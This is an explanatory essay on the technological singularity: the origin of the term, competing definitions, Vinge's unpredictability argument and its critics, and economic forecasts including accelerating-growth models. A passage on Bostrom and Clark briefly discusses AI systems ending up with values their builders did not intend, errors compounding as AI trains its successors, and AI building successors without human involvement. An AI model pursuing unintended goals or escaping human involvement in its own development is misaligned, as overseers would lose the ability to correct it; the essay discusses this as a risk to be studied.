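# Forecasting past the singularity: what can be predicted about economies after advanced AI, and whether human labour will stay valuable

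## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would occur when machines become more intelligent than people. Writers agree on little beyond that. Some use the word to mean a burst of extremely fast technological progress, others the arrival of the machines themselves, and others a date after which nobody can foresee anything. Under the last definition, there is no point in asking what will happen to jobs, wages or ownership, and people often use the word to end discussion of the economy.

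### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The one-sentence passage does not mention intelligent machines, and because it is Ulam's paraphrase, von Neumann may not have used the word himself.

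In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for any feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, though people who quote him sometimes omit that condition.

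Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon produce greater-than-human intelligence through computers, computer networks, close links between computers and their users, or biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Superhuman intelligence was essential to his definition, since without it fast progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Von Neumann usually gets the credit for the idea, but Vinge took him to be thinking of ordinary progress, which would not be a singularity by Vinge's definition.

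The inventor Ray Kurzweil attached dates and quantities to the idea, mostly by extrapolating past trends in computing. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives his date for the singularity as 2045. The *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005) predicts that civilisation in 2099 will perform 10<sup>60</sup> calculations per second, compared with 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> for a single human brain.

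### Three schools, and why they clash

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil made different predictions, which are easy to confuse when they appear under one heading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, tried to distinguish them in a short piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He described three schools of thought, each with a "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce further ones, so people are wrong to expect roughly as much change in the future as in the past. Its strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

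Vinge's school, the event horizon, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technical and social progress so far. Its core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the present, beyond just having better gadgets. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is an analogy with chess. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move next, and by the same reasoning would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

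The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to 0.9 others, the process would die out after about ten improvements, including the first, but if each led to 1.1 others, the hundredth round alone would bring nearly 14,000. On the strong claim, progress then continues rapidly to superintelligence, meaning minds far more powerful than human ones, before it meets any physical limit.

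The core claims are compatible. Technology could be speeding up, it could produce minds better than ours, and those minds could speed it up further. The strong claims contradict each other, as Yudkowsky showed with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster extends that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict a value for 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules this out because the forecaster is trying to outguess minds better than any human one. The strong intelligence explosion claim rules it out because the curve is too slow. The curve reflects what engineers achieved with human neurons, and progress should be much faster once the engineers run on transistors.

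Both objections apply to Kurzweil's figure for 2099. The other two schools also conflict to some extent, though the example does not show it. The claim that progress will surge until it nears the limits of physics is a prediction about the world after superhuman minds, and according to the strong event horizon claim, nobody can make such a prediction.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term, though his major groupings were much the same as Yudkowsky's. One of the nine is the inflexion point of a long S-shaped curve, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. Sandberg complained that writers often conflate developments that may well occur in parallel but need not.

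### Fast change, superhuman minds and unpredictability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a simpler division in a 1998 comment on Vinge, separating three properties of the singularity rather than sorting arguments about it as Yudkowsky did. "Verticality" is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true but the future turned out to be foreseeable, we should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

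Any of the properties could hold without the others, as some invented cases show.

Change can be fast without superhuman intelligence or unpredictability. If human engineers built a solar-powered factory that made copies of itself from desert sand, and the number of factories doubled every month, there would be 4,096 after a year. This would not require any mind smarter than the engineers were at the start. If the factories made only what was in a published catalogue, planners could also predict well in advance what shops would stock.

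Suppose a machine outthinks every human expert in every subject, but the law confines it to one building and lets it answer only one question a week, with a committee checking each answer. Superhuman intelligence would then exist, but the economy could still grow at two per cent a year, as it did before, and the finance ministry could forecast it about as well as before. Progress also need not speed up before such a machine arrives. Sandberg points out that machine intelligence rising at a steady rate would still overtake human intelligence that stayed the same.

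An economy can be unpredictable without rapid technological change or superhuman intelligence. If a country's technology had not changed for a century, but its rulers, who were ordinary people, redrew its laws, taxes and property titles by lottery every January, nobody could usefully predict who would own what, or who would work for whom, after the next draw.

Though artificial, these cases show that evidence of AI advancing quickly, or of AI having overtaken people, is not evidence that its consequences are unknowable. The unpredictability claim, that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superhuman intelligence exists, needs a separate argument. Bostrom doubted the claim, and thought it unfortunate that some people had made it part of the definition. He later more or less dropped the word "singularity". *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening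 chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, mentions the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the word only to say that the book is about something else.

Others still talk about the singularity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the world was in the singularity's "early stages" (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). By December Altman had placed it in the future again, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". These statements are hard to call wrong because, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the singularity has no agreed,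 measurable threshold.

The two men also seem to stress different properties. Clark points to AI working at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own, and tells his audience to expect rapid change. Altman's December remarks come closer to unpredictability. He said it is hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. But Sanders reports that Altman also wants governments to limit how far the models get ahead of people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". If that is possible, how much we can foresee depends partly on what governments decide, which would be odd if the singularity were unpredictable by definition.

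### What the metaphor implies

Some of the confusion comes from the borrowed word itself. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/*x* has one at zero, where it is undefined, and its size grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. The absolute value of *x* is also irregular at zero, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1, but its value stays finite. Vinge used this wider sense in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explaining that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and that nothing need become infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, which is a much weaker claim than that it is unknowable.

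Infinities in physics usually indicate a problem with the theory. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the pull between two points quadruples each time the distance between them halves, so it would be infinite at zero distance. The force between real bodies never becomes infinite because they have a size and collide long before their centres meet. Sandberg notes that singularities in both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity mark the limits within which the theories apply, and he extends this point to models of growth. When a growth model reaches infinity on some future date, factors it leaves out will probably take over as the date approaches. For example, several researchers fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite at a definite time, but the actual population has departed from that curve since 1970.

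Kurzweil expects quantities that are enormous but finite. He prefers to compare the singularity with the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which no light can escape. He finds it difficult to see beyond the singularity, much as it is difficult to see beyond an event horizon. But physicists have learned a fair amount about black holes by reasoning, without entering one, and he thinks people can reason about the singularity in the same way.

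Properly understood, the metaphor describes the failure of a particular model. Extending the last fifty years of wage data may well be useless for forecasting wages after superhuman machines arrive. We can't tell from the metaphor whether reasoning from scarcity, ownership and what people want to buy would be equally useless.

### AGI, transition and end state

For questions about work, the relevant threshold may come earlier than Good's or Vinge's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Some authors also include physical work, which matters because an economy with excellent software but clumsy robots would still need people for physical tasks. AGI does not have to be superhuman. A machine that equals a competent accountant at a tenth of the price is enough to disrupt the market for accountants.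 Writers often fail to distinguish AGI from superhuman AI. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, for instance, introduces the singularity as the anticipated creation of AGI and then defines its trigger as AI "comprehensively more intelligent than humans".

The period a forecast covers also matters. The transition is the period when machines take over much of human work while jobs, ownership and institutions are still adjusting. The end state is the economy after most of that adjustment. Technology may still be improving by then, but it is largely settled who does what work, who owns the machines, and how people without wages get an income.

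The transition to an economy with advanced AI can go badly even if the end state is good, and the reverse is also possible. A question about the transition is whether a fifty-year-old translator with a mortgage will find other work before her savings run out, while a question about the end state is whether anybody in her grandchildren's economy can live by selling their labour. A country might go through twenty miserable years and emerge with everyone comfortable, or it might move painlessly to an economy in which a few families own nearly everything.

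The transition could last much longer than the emergence of superhuman intelligence. Vinge contrasts a "soft takeoff", in which that intelligence emerges over years, with a "hard takeoff", which might be over in less than 100 hours. Even if it emerged in a week, pension systems, property law and people's careers could need decades to catch up. However, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion happens. If so, people may settle some features of the end state quite early, possibly without meaning to.

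Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that, on the way to the singularity, automation would replace jobs at ever higher levels and leave the truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of mass technological unemployment finally came true. Vinge said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity. This leaves open how much anyone can foresee about the world once superhuman machines exist, and what happens to the value of human work, during the transition and in the end state, when machines can do most of it cheaply.

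## The argument that the world after superhuman AI cannot be predicted

Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction. In the 1960s he sold a story about artificially amplified intelligence, and he thought the important sequel would be about the first human with an amplified mind. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong article on reasoning about agents cleverer than oneself, quotes Vinge's account of the failure, in which he had simply extrapolated from existing technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

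By 1993 Vinge thought that other writers of technically careful science fiction were having the same trouble and felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire within our own solar system seemed to belong to a time after superhuman minds appeared. Two years later he told Wired that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview included in Elon University's records of past predictions.

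Vinge's favourite illustration was a goldfish, because he thought we would be as unable to understand a world with superhuman minds as a goldfish is to understand ours. In the interview *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he contrasts the goldfish with Mark Twain, brought to the present by time machine. Twain would need a day or two of explanation and would then probably have a very good time, but no explanation would make the goldfish understand our world. Earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected but that people could understand once they were explained.

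The comparison is about understanding, but the argument's conclusion is about prediction, and either is possible without the other. Twain could follow an explanation of antibiotics, but he could not have predicted them in 1900. A goldfish that swims to the surface when the lid of its tank opens has correctly predicted human behaviour without understanding it.

### The argument in steps

Vinge never set the argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

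1. Once superhuman minds exist, what they do will largely determine what happens in the world.
2. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as clever as that mind.
3. People are not as clever as superhuman minds would be.
4. So people today cannot know what the world will be like once superhuman minds exist.

In the third premise, Vinge has in mind machines that he expected to differ from human minds in kind as well as in speed. He calls a human-like mind running a million times faster only "weakly" superhuman, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. If so, people could not match them just by thinking for longer.

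Vinge allowed an exception for people whose intelligence had been raised by technology. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) published a 2008 conversation in which Vinge recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him that the change would be perfectly clear to those taking part, and that Moravec intended "to ride that curve". Vinge granted that unintelligibility might then be moot. The exception is not much help to someone choosing a career or a pension this year, whose intelligence has not been raised.

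The argument's conclusion also does not follow from its premises alone. Because the second premise is about what a mind will do and the conclusion is about what the world will be like, the conclusion follows only if anyone who cannot foresee the mind's actions also cannot foresee their results.

### Predicting moves and predicting wins

Chess allows a test of that assumption, because machines have played it better than any person for decades. Part of Vinge's reasoning holds, since a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to foresee all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this applies only to people working without machine aid, because a second copy of the program would reveal the move. But the same article points out that as we grow more confident of a chess program's power, we become surer that it will win, even though we are less sure of its next move.

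Yudkowsky gives a human example in *Belief in Intelligence*, in which Garry Kasparov plays Mr G, a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is far too weak a player to tell their levels apart. He would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. He still expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief that Kasparov is the better player. He can predict the result because he knows Kasparov's goal and trusts him to be good at achieving it.

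*Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and an opponent with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose can give each a probability of 5%. At every turn, RandomBlue picks its move at random using the probabilities she has assigned to Deep Blue's moves. She therefore always has the same expectations about the next move from either program, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that looks terrible probably is terrible if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, she has probably missed something. With unlimited computing power, she could work out the end of the game from her beliefs about each move, but a real opponent can't, and does better by reasoning directly about the result.

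We can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it in cases that involve neither chess nor great intelligence. Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he expects to reach the airport. A reader commenting on the essay gave a simpler example. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we know roughly what the temperature will be next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

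So people can sometimes predict outcomes without predicting the actions that lead to them, and without being as intelligent as whoever chooses those actions. This refutes the argument as stated. But it is unclear how much of the world after superhuman AI can be predicted this way, because chess has several features that make outcomes easier to predict, and the world may lack them.

The most important condition for predicting an outcome from a player's skill is knowing the player's goal. If spectators don't know whether a superhuman player is playing ordinary chess or the variant in which the first to lose all their pieces wins, they can infer almost nothing from its skill about how the board will look at the end.

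*Vingean uncertainty* offers a partial answer to this argument. If we found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could guess that the pipes needed to keep their shape and that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for. Almost any large project needs energy and materials, so a forecaster could infer that superhuman minds would probably want plenty of both, but not what they would do with them or whether people would get a share.

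Knowing the goal also helps less when two strong players want opposite things. If Deep Blue plays an equally good copy of itself, we know that each side wants to win, but we can't predict which will. And even when we can predict that Kasparov will win, the game could end in an enormous number of positions, so we still can't predict what will happen to a particular pawn. People asking about the economy after AI often want to know both whether output will rise and whether there will be work for them. The question about work is closer to asking what will happen to the pawn than to asking who will win.

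### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the argument while it was still fairly new. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members were enthusiastic about future technology.

In his comment, Bostrom argued that a person convinced that nothing can be known about the world after superhuman minds would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome. She could not tell whether her actions would help or harm. A year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had noted that if the singularity is by definition the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it does not occur for anybody who manages to make one meaningful prediction, however fast everything else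 accelerates.

The point about steering shows that nobody can consistently hold the strong claim and also recommend a course of action for the sake of what comes afterwards. The claim could still be true, since a belief can be both discouraging and correct. Vinge (1993) comes close to doing both. He holds that people are free to set the initial conditions so that things happen in less harmful ways, though he adds that the right nudge may not be clear. On the email list, Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, drew the opposite lesson and called it dangerous to suppose that anyone can usefully forecast across decades of dramatic growth, because that creates a mirage of control. This is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast, but a weaker reason to distrust one that states its assumptions and is revised when they fail.

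Bostrom also tried to show that prediction was possible by making some predictions himself. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He then sketched a more general method, which he called the track hypothesis. He argued that people will build the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. With advanced technology it could make the world conform to those values, and it would not want to change the most basic of them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and work out what arrangement of the world would contain as much as possible of each thing valued. Bostrom described these arrangements as attractors, meaning states that events would move towards once they were on the corresponding track.

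This method uses the same inference as the chess example, and here the builders supply the goal. Bostrom named two ways it could fail. The builders might make a serious mistake and create a machine with values they did not intend. Even when a machine's values are known, it can be hard to predict what world they would lead to. For example, nobody can say what the universe would look like if it contained as much pleasure as possible.

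A mistake looks more dangerous if AI systems train their own successors. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical method, 99.9% accurate, for making AI systems do what people intend. If each generation of AI passed its errors on to the next, accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The model is crude, because real errors may not build up so regularly and people could correct some of them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the outcome will be what the builders wanted.

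Bostrom also suggested that if many independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Predicting it this way requires less knowledge of what each agent wants. Suppose three people open bakeries, one for love of bread, another for money and another to please her father. Whatever their motives, they all have to cover the rent, so after ten years most of the bakeries still open will be ones that can.

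Competition does not remove the problem of goals, however. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, objected that Hanson's mathematical paper on behaviour after the singularity began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions about the structure and motivations" of the superintelligence. If there were only one superintelligence, which Bostrom suspected might happen, no rival would punish it for wasting resources. Even if there were many, we could infer more from competition about how they would treat scarce resources than about how they would treat people.

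In his own comment, Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison because it assumes that minds lie on a single line from stupid to clever, and that none can understand another much further along. He thought the important divide was whether a mind is capable of abstract understanding, which goldfish seem to lack. People have language and can reason about almost anything, including minds unlike their own. Even quite stupid computers can deal with most things if somebody explains them in enough detail. New kinds of mind might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but Hanson saw little reason to think people couldn't develop them or learn them from an explanation. Groups also manage systems that no single member understands.

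An earlier message to the list, *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), made the same point as a challenge. Researchers in AI, psychology and neuroscience have developed concepts that let us imagine a whole "zoo of possible minds", with the strengths and weaknesses of each. If superhuman minds were entirely beyond our understanding, all those concepts would have missed whatever was most important. Hanson thought it more likely that our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities", as it always has. If so, rather than stopping at a wall, forecasts can be extended a little with better analysis, and the near future is easier to predict than the distant future.

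Hanson's argument is strong against the goldfish comparison, but it does not show how well we can forecast. People may be able to understand something given enough time and a patient explanation, yet be unable to work it out beforehand. For example, if a machine examines 100 million chess positions in a second, a person checking one position a second without sleep would take more than three years to repeat the work. She could understand every step but would finish long after the game had ended.

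Hal Finney, another contributor to the list, defended prediction by pointing out that creatures without any understanding still cope with people. Butterflies treat humans as large animals to avoid, and cockroaches thrive in our kitchens. Their models capture hardly anything about us but are good enough for the insects' purposes. We might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about minds whose inner life we could never understand. But avoiding large animals does not help a butterfly when somebody ploughs up the meadow, and the events people most want to foresee after superhuman AI are probably on that scale.

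The physicist Michael Nielsen, who questioned more of the argument's steps than the others did, doubted that superhuman machines would necessarily take charge of everything people care about. He pointed out that Richard Feynman, for all his intelligence, never ran for president. He also noted that bacteria and humans can both be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly need different things. Machines might likewise occupy a niche that people barely use, which would leave large areas of human life as predictable as before. The philosopher Max More doubted that everything would change at once, because he thought even a superhuman mind would have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Neither man showed that these possibilities were likely, but because of them the first premise needs an argument of its own.

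Nielsen then argued that an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have grounds for giving its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. By that standard the strong claim is extremely ambitious, because defending it would require showing that no evidence or reasoning could ever make any possible future more likely than any other.

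Clemmensen took roughly that position. In a message that Hanson quoted in July 1998, he maintained that it was impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson answered that most people can't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but others can. Even if no one has a method now, Clemmensen had not shown that there can't be one.

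Nielsen's standard is hard to apply because giving outcomes equal probabilities requires a list of outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about future wages might give a 50% chance to a rise and 50% to a fall. If she then splits "down" into "down a little" and "down a lot" and gives all three outcomes equal probabilities, the chance of a rise becomes one in three, although she has learned nothing. The outcome that matters may also be missing from her list. According to another message in the July thread, this was Vinge's real worry. People in 1798 could not predict 1898 because of ordinary ignorance, whereas Vinge was concerned with "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". A forecaster can reserve some probability for outcomes she has not thought of, but she can't do much to plan for them.

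Her reserve need not cover every possibility, because she can rule some out. Nielsen argued that we can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, which gives us good reason to think that no machine will ever send signals that fast. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long to solve, even for moderately large cases.

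The research group AI Impacts gives a more familiar example. In a model of pinball, a small uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disc. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or roughly 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disc. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so even a superintelligence could not predict the path any further.

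But as a sceptical reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, we know the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Unlike the forecast about Kasparov, this one does not depend on what anybody wants. Some economic forecasts might be similar. If there is only so much land within an hour of a city centre, no inventor can fit a large garden there for everyone.

Nielsen conceded that the limits he had listed were "arguably not so interesting". He wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, which is hard enough to forecast within our existing society.

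### Vinge's reply

In his reply, Vinge noted that most people he had talked to doubted that anybody could build a mind equal to a human one, while these commentators objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He restated his position in what he called its mild form, which he still thought very credible. He said that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

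Vinge wrote that his intuition still supported the strong form of the argument. He gave some reasons, but admitted that several of them depended on guesses about what superhuman minds would be like. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level reasoning could understand higher minds in a general way, and over the previous five or ten years he had come to find that view more plausible. Much of human thinking is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might be similar, with a conscious part that was not much deeper than a person's but drew on vastly better intuition. Vinge found such a creature fairly imaginable.

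Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge did not, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds himself, and that if they emerged slowly, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". This suggests he thought speculation could teach us something.

The discussion that followed ended in partial agreement and some irritation. Hanson wrote on 7 September that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" was hard to object to. He thought they still disagreed about timing. Nearly everyone would accept that the world might be hard to imagine after a billion years of progress, but Vinge expected the same within a few years of the first superhuman machines. By 16 September Hanson had concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to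 "big changes will come when we get superhumans", with no testable analysis.

Hanson's reading of Vinge may have been too generous. In Blaschke's interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003), Vinge again called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side" of it, and in 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. So he still believed the strong claim, although he had mainly defended the milder one when critics pressed him for arguments in 1998.

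### Economic forecasts under the milder claim

The milder claim is easy to accept, but it still makes forecasting harder for economists, to a degree that depends on the information a forecast requires.

Some forecasts need hardly any understanding of the technology. If a machine will keep a shop's accounts for £5 a week, and there are enough machines to go round, an owner who only wants accurate accounts will not pay a person £20 for the same work. That holds even if no human could follow the machine's methods. This is a conditional forecast, meaning that it states what follows if certain assumptions hold. The assumptions here are about the machine's price, its availability and what the owner wants, and Vinge's goldfish analogy has no bearing on them.

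The bookkeeper's chance of finding other work depends partly on what customers buy with the money they save, and superhuman research may produce goods that nobody has yet imagined. A forecaster who doesn't know what these goods are, or whether they will need human workers, will struggle to predict which occupations will grow. The milder claim therefore weakens forecasts about particular jobs and industries more than forecasts about how a cheap substitute affects the price of the work it replaces.

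Vinge's milder claim, that the new progress differs in kind from the old, also affects how far economists can rely on past data. An economist might find that, over the last fifty years, each new wave of machinery created about as many jobs as it destroyed. But those machines could do only some human tasks. If Vinge's claim is right, the record may still be a guide, but economists would have to explain why the mechanism that produced it would keep working.

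The chess comparison also hides the possibility that the rules will change. Deep Blue could not move its rooks diagonally, but the rules of an economy are laws and customs that people made, and powerful actors sometimes change them. A forecast about who will earn income from machines usually assumes that today's owners, or people who buy from them, will still have legal title and that courts will enforce it. Most economic forecasts can take this for granted over ten years. If superhuman minds are at work during those years, the assumption needs defending and is perhaps the weakest one in the forecast.

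Jack Clark sounds like Vinge but continues to make forecasts. In his May 2026 essay, he gives a probability of 60% or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and about 30% for 2027. He writes that if this happens, we will cross into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", and the heading of his closing remarks refers to staring into a black hole.

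Clark makes the milder claim, as his word "nearly" shows. He never argues that such a future is unknowable, and much of the essay is about what to expect from it. He predicts large productivity gains in everything AI touches. Assuming that demand for AI continues to exceed the supply of computing capacity, he expects a political struggle over who gets access, and he doubts that market incentives alone would distribute access in the way that does the most good. He also expects the slow parts of the economy, such as drug trials, to hold up the fast ones. As a hypothetical example, if a drug needs four years of laboratory work and six of trials, doing the laboratory work a hundred times faster still leaves a wait of just over six years.

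His boldest prediction is that a growing share of business would go to companies that own a lot of computers or spend heavily on AI services, and that employ few workers compared with today's firms. This would happen because extra money would buy more when spent on AI than on staff. These companies would increasingly trade with one another, forming a "machine economy" inside the human one, and AI systems might eventually run some of them without any people.

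Clark can make these predictions without guessing what superhuman researchers will discover. He reasons from scarce compute, slow physical processes and firms that spend money where it gets the best return, so his forecasts are closer to Yudkowsky's confidence that Kasparov would win than to a prediction of Kasparov's next move. Forecasts of this kind depend on their assumptions, and some of Clark's would fail if compute became plentiful or governments decided who could own the machines. He gives odds and a date for automated AI research, but not for any of the economic changes he expects to follow.

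## How faster change shortens the reach of a forecast

The world after advanced AI could also become hard to predict because more might happen each year, even if people could follow everything the machines did. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles its output in about 23 years. If output doubled every year instead, it would grow 1,024-fold in a decade, which takes about 230 years at 3%. A ten-year forecast would then span as much growth as a forecast for the 2250s does now.

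It can therefore help to measure how far ahead a forecast looks in doublings of output as well as in years. World output rose about 99-fold between 1820 and 2019, or slightly less than seven doublings, according to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). To look seven doublings ahead, a forecaster in 1820 would have had to foresee electric light, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet. In an economy that doubled yearly, the same amount of growth would take about seven years.

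Doublings are only a rough measure of change, because output can double without much else changing. The imaginary desert factories copied themselves every month but made only products listed in a published catalogue. Some things also change at the same pace however fast the economy grows. A demographer can estimate how many 40-year-olds there will be in ten years because nearly all of them are 30 now. Fast growth does more to weaken forecasts of what people will make, buy and do for a living.

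### Growth that speeds up

If growth were fast but steady, a forecaster's reach would be short but would stay the same from year to year. It shrinks over time only if growth itself speeds up. A simple equation covers both cases:

*dY/dt* = *aY*<sup>1+*b*</sup>

Here *Y* is output, *dY/dt* is how fast it is rising, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *aY*<sup>*b*</sup>. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is always *a*, and output grows exponentially. If *b* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people with more resources have more ideas.

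In that second case, output becomes infinite on a definite date. Under the equation, the quantity *Y*<sup>−*b*</sup>, which shrinks as output grows, falls at a constant rate, *ab*. If output starts at *Y*<sub>0</sub>, this quantity reaches zero at time 1/(*abY*<sub>0</sub><sup>*b*</sup>), when *Y* becomes infinite.

If output starts at 1 and *a* is 0.03, growth begins at 3% a year. Output then becomes infinite after 33 years if *b* is 1, 67 years if *b* is 0.5, and 333 years if *b* is 0.1. Early data would hardly distinguish these cases. After ten years, output is up by 35% if *b* is zero, 38% if it is 0.5 and 43% if it is 1, and one bad recession could hide the difference.

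As growth accelerates, forecasting gets harder because the same number of years covers more doublings. With *b* = 1, a ten-year forecast covers about half a doubling if made at the start and two doublings if made in year 20. A ten-year forecast made in year 24 would run past the date when the model reaches infinity.

The infinity is a sign that the model has failed, as with the infinite force in Newton's law of gravitation. The date is no more reliable than the estimate of *b*. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an equation of this kind to about 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world had about 8.3 billion people early that year, according to Selecciones (2026), and its population growth rate has halved since peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968. Yakovenko used data up to 2023 and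 got a date of 2030, while *End of the world in 2026?* gives settings that put the date around 2100 and still match the data reasonably well.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) made a more careful attempt, using output instead of population. He added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. He estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

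That last figure depends on the equation having the right form, and Roodman himself found signs that it doesn't. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths he simulated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the equation implies. He takes the infinity as a hint that output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy might collapse after destroying something it needs. In either case, the economy would be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

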